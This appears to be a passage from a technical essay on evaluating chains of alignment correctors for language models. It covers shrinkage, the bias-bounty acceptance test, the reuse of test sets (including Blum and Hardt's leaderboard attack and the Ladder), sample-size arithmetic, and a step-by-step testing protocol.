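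Another option is to intervene only on likely errors, as routers, inspectors and MarkovScale's skipping rule do. Each correction is still full size, but fewer answers receive one. Suppose a corrector would repair 3% of all answers and damage 2%. Applying it to a random half of the answers halves both figures, for a net gain of 0.5 points instead of 1. This is a kind of shrinkage because it halves the change in every average, but it leaves the ratio of repairs to damage unchanged. Suppose instead that a checker recognises errors well enough to let through 80% of the repairs and only a quarter of the damage. The system then repairs 2.4% of all answers and damages 0.5%, for a net gain of 1.9 points.

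Developers can also penalise divergence from the upstream model during training. For an ideal corrector that reweights whole answers, this penalty acts as shrinkage, because making it ten times as strong makes every correction to the log-probabilities a tenth as large, apart from normalisation. A trained rewriter may respond differently, because the penalty limits only the average change. The rewriter could leave most answers unchanged and still make a few large, harmful edits.

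If the penalty on each corrector in a chain measures only its departure from the version just before it, many small departures can add up to a large one. A penalty for departing from the original upstream model limits the total departure, much as Zhang and Yu's stopping rule limits the total step size.

| Method | What becomes smaller | Is it true shrinkage? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling logits | Every change to the logits | Yes |
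| Limiting edit size | The number of words changed | No |
| Correcting only likely errors | The number of answers changed | No |
| Penalising divergence | The average change in probabilities | Yes for ideal reweighting, no for a trained rewriter |

### Testing a correction before keeping it

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) presents an acceptance test that guards against useless patches and harm to particular groups. In a bias bounty, an organisation pays outsiders to find groups for which its model performs badly. Under this test, each participant must submit a rule that identifies the group and a model that does better on it. Requiring a better model excludes groups that are simply hard to predict, such as blurry photographs.

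The procedure works as follows:

1. On held-out data, measure the group's share of all examples, μ, and the amount Δ by which the new model lowers the average loss within the group.
2. Accept the patch if μ × Δ, which is the improvement in the overall loss, is at least ¾ε, where ε is a target that the organiser sets in advance.
3. Use the new model for the group and the existing system for everyone else.
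4. Check every group from earlier patches. If an older version of the system did sufficiently better on one of them, send that group back to the older version. Repeat until no group needs a repair.

For example, a patch that lowers the loss by 20 percentage points for 5% of users lowers the overall loss by 1 point. With ε = 0.02, the threshold is 1.5 points, so the test rejects the patch.

With enough held-out data, every accepted patch lowers the true overall loss by at least ε/2. Since the loss starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0, the system can accept at most 2/ε patches, including repairs. For ε = 0.02, the limit is 100. The process must therefore end with either a nearly optimal system or one that nobody can find a way to improve.

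Most boosting theorems require the models' outputs to be added together, but this proof needs only a loss between 0 and 1 for each example, which a judge could supply for text. The theorem should therefore also cover correctors that rewrite answers, although Globus-Harris and colleagues tested only predictions from tabular data. In a correction chain, a repair would give some users the answer from an earlier stage.

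The protection for earlier groups is weak when they are small. A group's loss can rise up to ε/μ above its best earlier value, where μ is the group's share of users. With ε = 0.02, that is 4 points for a group containing half of all users and 20 points for a group containing a tenth. Guaranteeing the results for 1,000 submissions with 95% confidence, including the protection for earlier groups, takes about 142 million held-out examples at the same ε. Developers can use the procedure, but they will rarely have enough graded answers for the guarantee.

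In experiments on US census data, later patches often harmed earlier groups, so repairs were common. The procedure protects only groups that someone has already submitted. When the system predicted incomes in Oregon, patches for young and middle-aged people raised the error for Native Americans, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders, a group that nobody had yet submitted.

Globus-Harris and colleagues also tried the framework with 83 students in 36 teams. One of the most successful teams had 15 patches accepted. The first two, for men and for women, lowered the overall error from 28.0% to 17.0%, and the other 13 lowered it only to 16.7%. This version of the framework did not protect the held-out data from overuse, so some of the small later gains may not be real.

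An acceptance test can't detect problems that are missing from its data. If the held-out questions include few from speakers of a particular language, a corrector can serve those users badly and still pass. An organisation may also have little reason to look for such gaps. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) describes concerns that companies running their own bias bounties have a conflict of interest and lack incentives to act on the findings.

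### How reusing one test set misleads

A test set becomes less reliable each time developers use its results to decide what to try next. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a useless corrector and accepts any version whose measured gain is at least two standard errors. Each version has a 2.3% chance of passing by luck, so if the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 37%.

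In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) show how far this can go in machine-learning competitions, where a public leaderboard scores every submission on the same hidden labels. In their "boosting attack", a participant submits random guesses at yes-or-no labels, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote. Each submission kept is, by luck, slightly better than chance on the hidden labels, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 400 random submissions, the vote would be right on about 57% of the labels, by a rough calculation. On new data it would be right only half the time.

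Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives a participant a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.01, a participant's score can improve only about 100 times, so participants learn little about the hidden labels however many submissions they make. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error of the best score can grow with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. With the Ladder, the error is at most on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), which barely grows with k.

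The margin is hard to choose in advance, so a second version of the Ladder calculates it from the data. The margin is one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best, compared example by example. Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 submissions from a real competition on photo quality, and the rankings hardly changed. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the small change in rankings means the margin did almost no harm.

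In a correction chain, each candidate corrector is a submission. Developers can have a separate team or program test it and report only whether it passed, as the bias-bounty procedure does. If several teams share a test set, it needs to be larger. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if one participant holds several accounts, the number of test examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

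### How many test questions a small gain needs

Suppose again that a corrector repairs 3% of all answers and damages 2%, for a net gain of 1 percentage point. If each test question scores +1 for a repair, −1 for damage and 0 for no change, the average score is 0.01 and the variance is 0.03 + 0.02 − 0.01² = 0.0499. With n questions, the standard error of the average is therefore √(0.0499/n). A test of about 2,000 questions would be expected to show 60 repairs and 40 damaged answers, with a standard error of half a percentage point, so the gain would equal two standard errors.

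Even then, the measured gain will fall below two standard errors about half the time, because it is as likely to be below the true gain as above it. Reaching that threshold 80% of the time takes about 4,000 questions.

These figures assume that the judge grades each answer both before and after correction. If developers instead graded uncorrected answers to one set of questions and corrected answers to another, they would need about 12,500 questions in each set, assuming about 80% of the answers were good.

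Smaller groups need their own samples, because measuring a one-point gain for a group that makes up a tenth of users still takes 2,000 questions from that group. Rare but serious damage is harder to rule out. If a test of n questions finds no dangerous answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n. For 2,000 questions, that limit is about one dangerous answer in 670.

### A test protocol for a chain

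Each of the following precautions addresses a problem that has appeared in theory or in practice, but no experiment described here has tested all of them together on a long chain of alignment correctors.

1. **Write the plan first.** Before training, separate the questions into a training set, a development set for tuning, a test set for accepting correctors and a final set that nobody uses until the end. List the groups that need protection and the greatest loss that each may suffer.
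2. **Retrain on current outputs.** Run the existing chain on the training questions, sample several answers to each, and train the next corrector on those answers. Include good answers, so that it learns to leave them alone.
3. **Tune on the development set.** Choose the logit weight, edit limit or checking threshold there. LLMBoost's weight sweep shows how easily the best of several noisy scores can look like a real improvement.
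4. **Count repairs and damage separately.** Report both for each protected group, and count dangerous answers on their own.
5. **Use a different judge.** The judge should have had no part in training, and it should not know which version came later. People should grade a sample too.
6. **Compare with other uses of the same compute.** Give the same budget to a single larger corrector, to more training for the first corrector, or to choosing among several answers from the upstream model. Count the cost of running the system as well as training it.
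7. **Follow the stopping rule.** For example, the plan might allow two attempts at each of five positions in the chain, and end the chain when both attempts at a position fail. That makes at most ten tests. Requiring a gain of 2.6 standard errors instead of 2 keeps the chance of accepting any useless corrector at about 5%, but a true gain of one point then needs about 3,400 questions to reach the threshold.
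8. **Test the finished chain once on the final set.** Include the upstream model alone and every shorter version of the chain. If a shorter version does as well within the margin of error, use that one.
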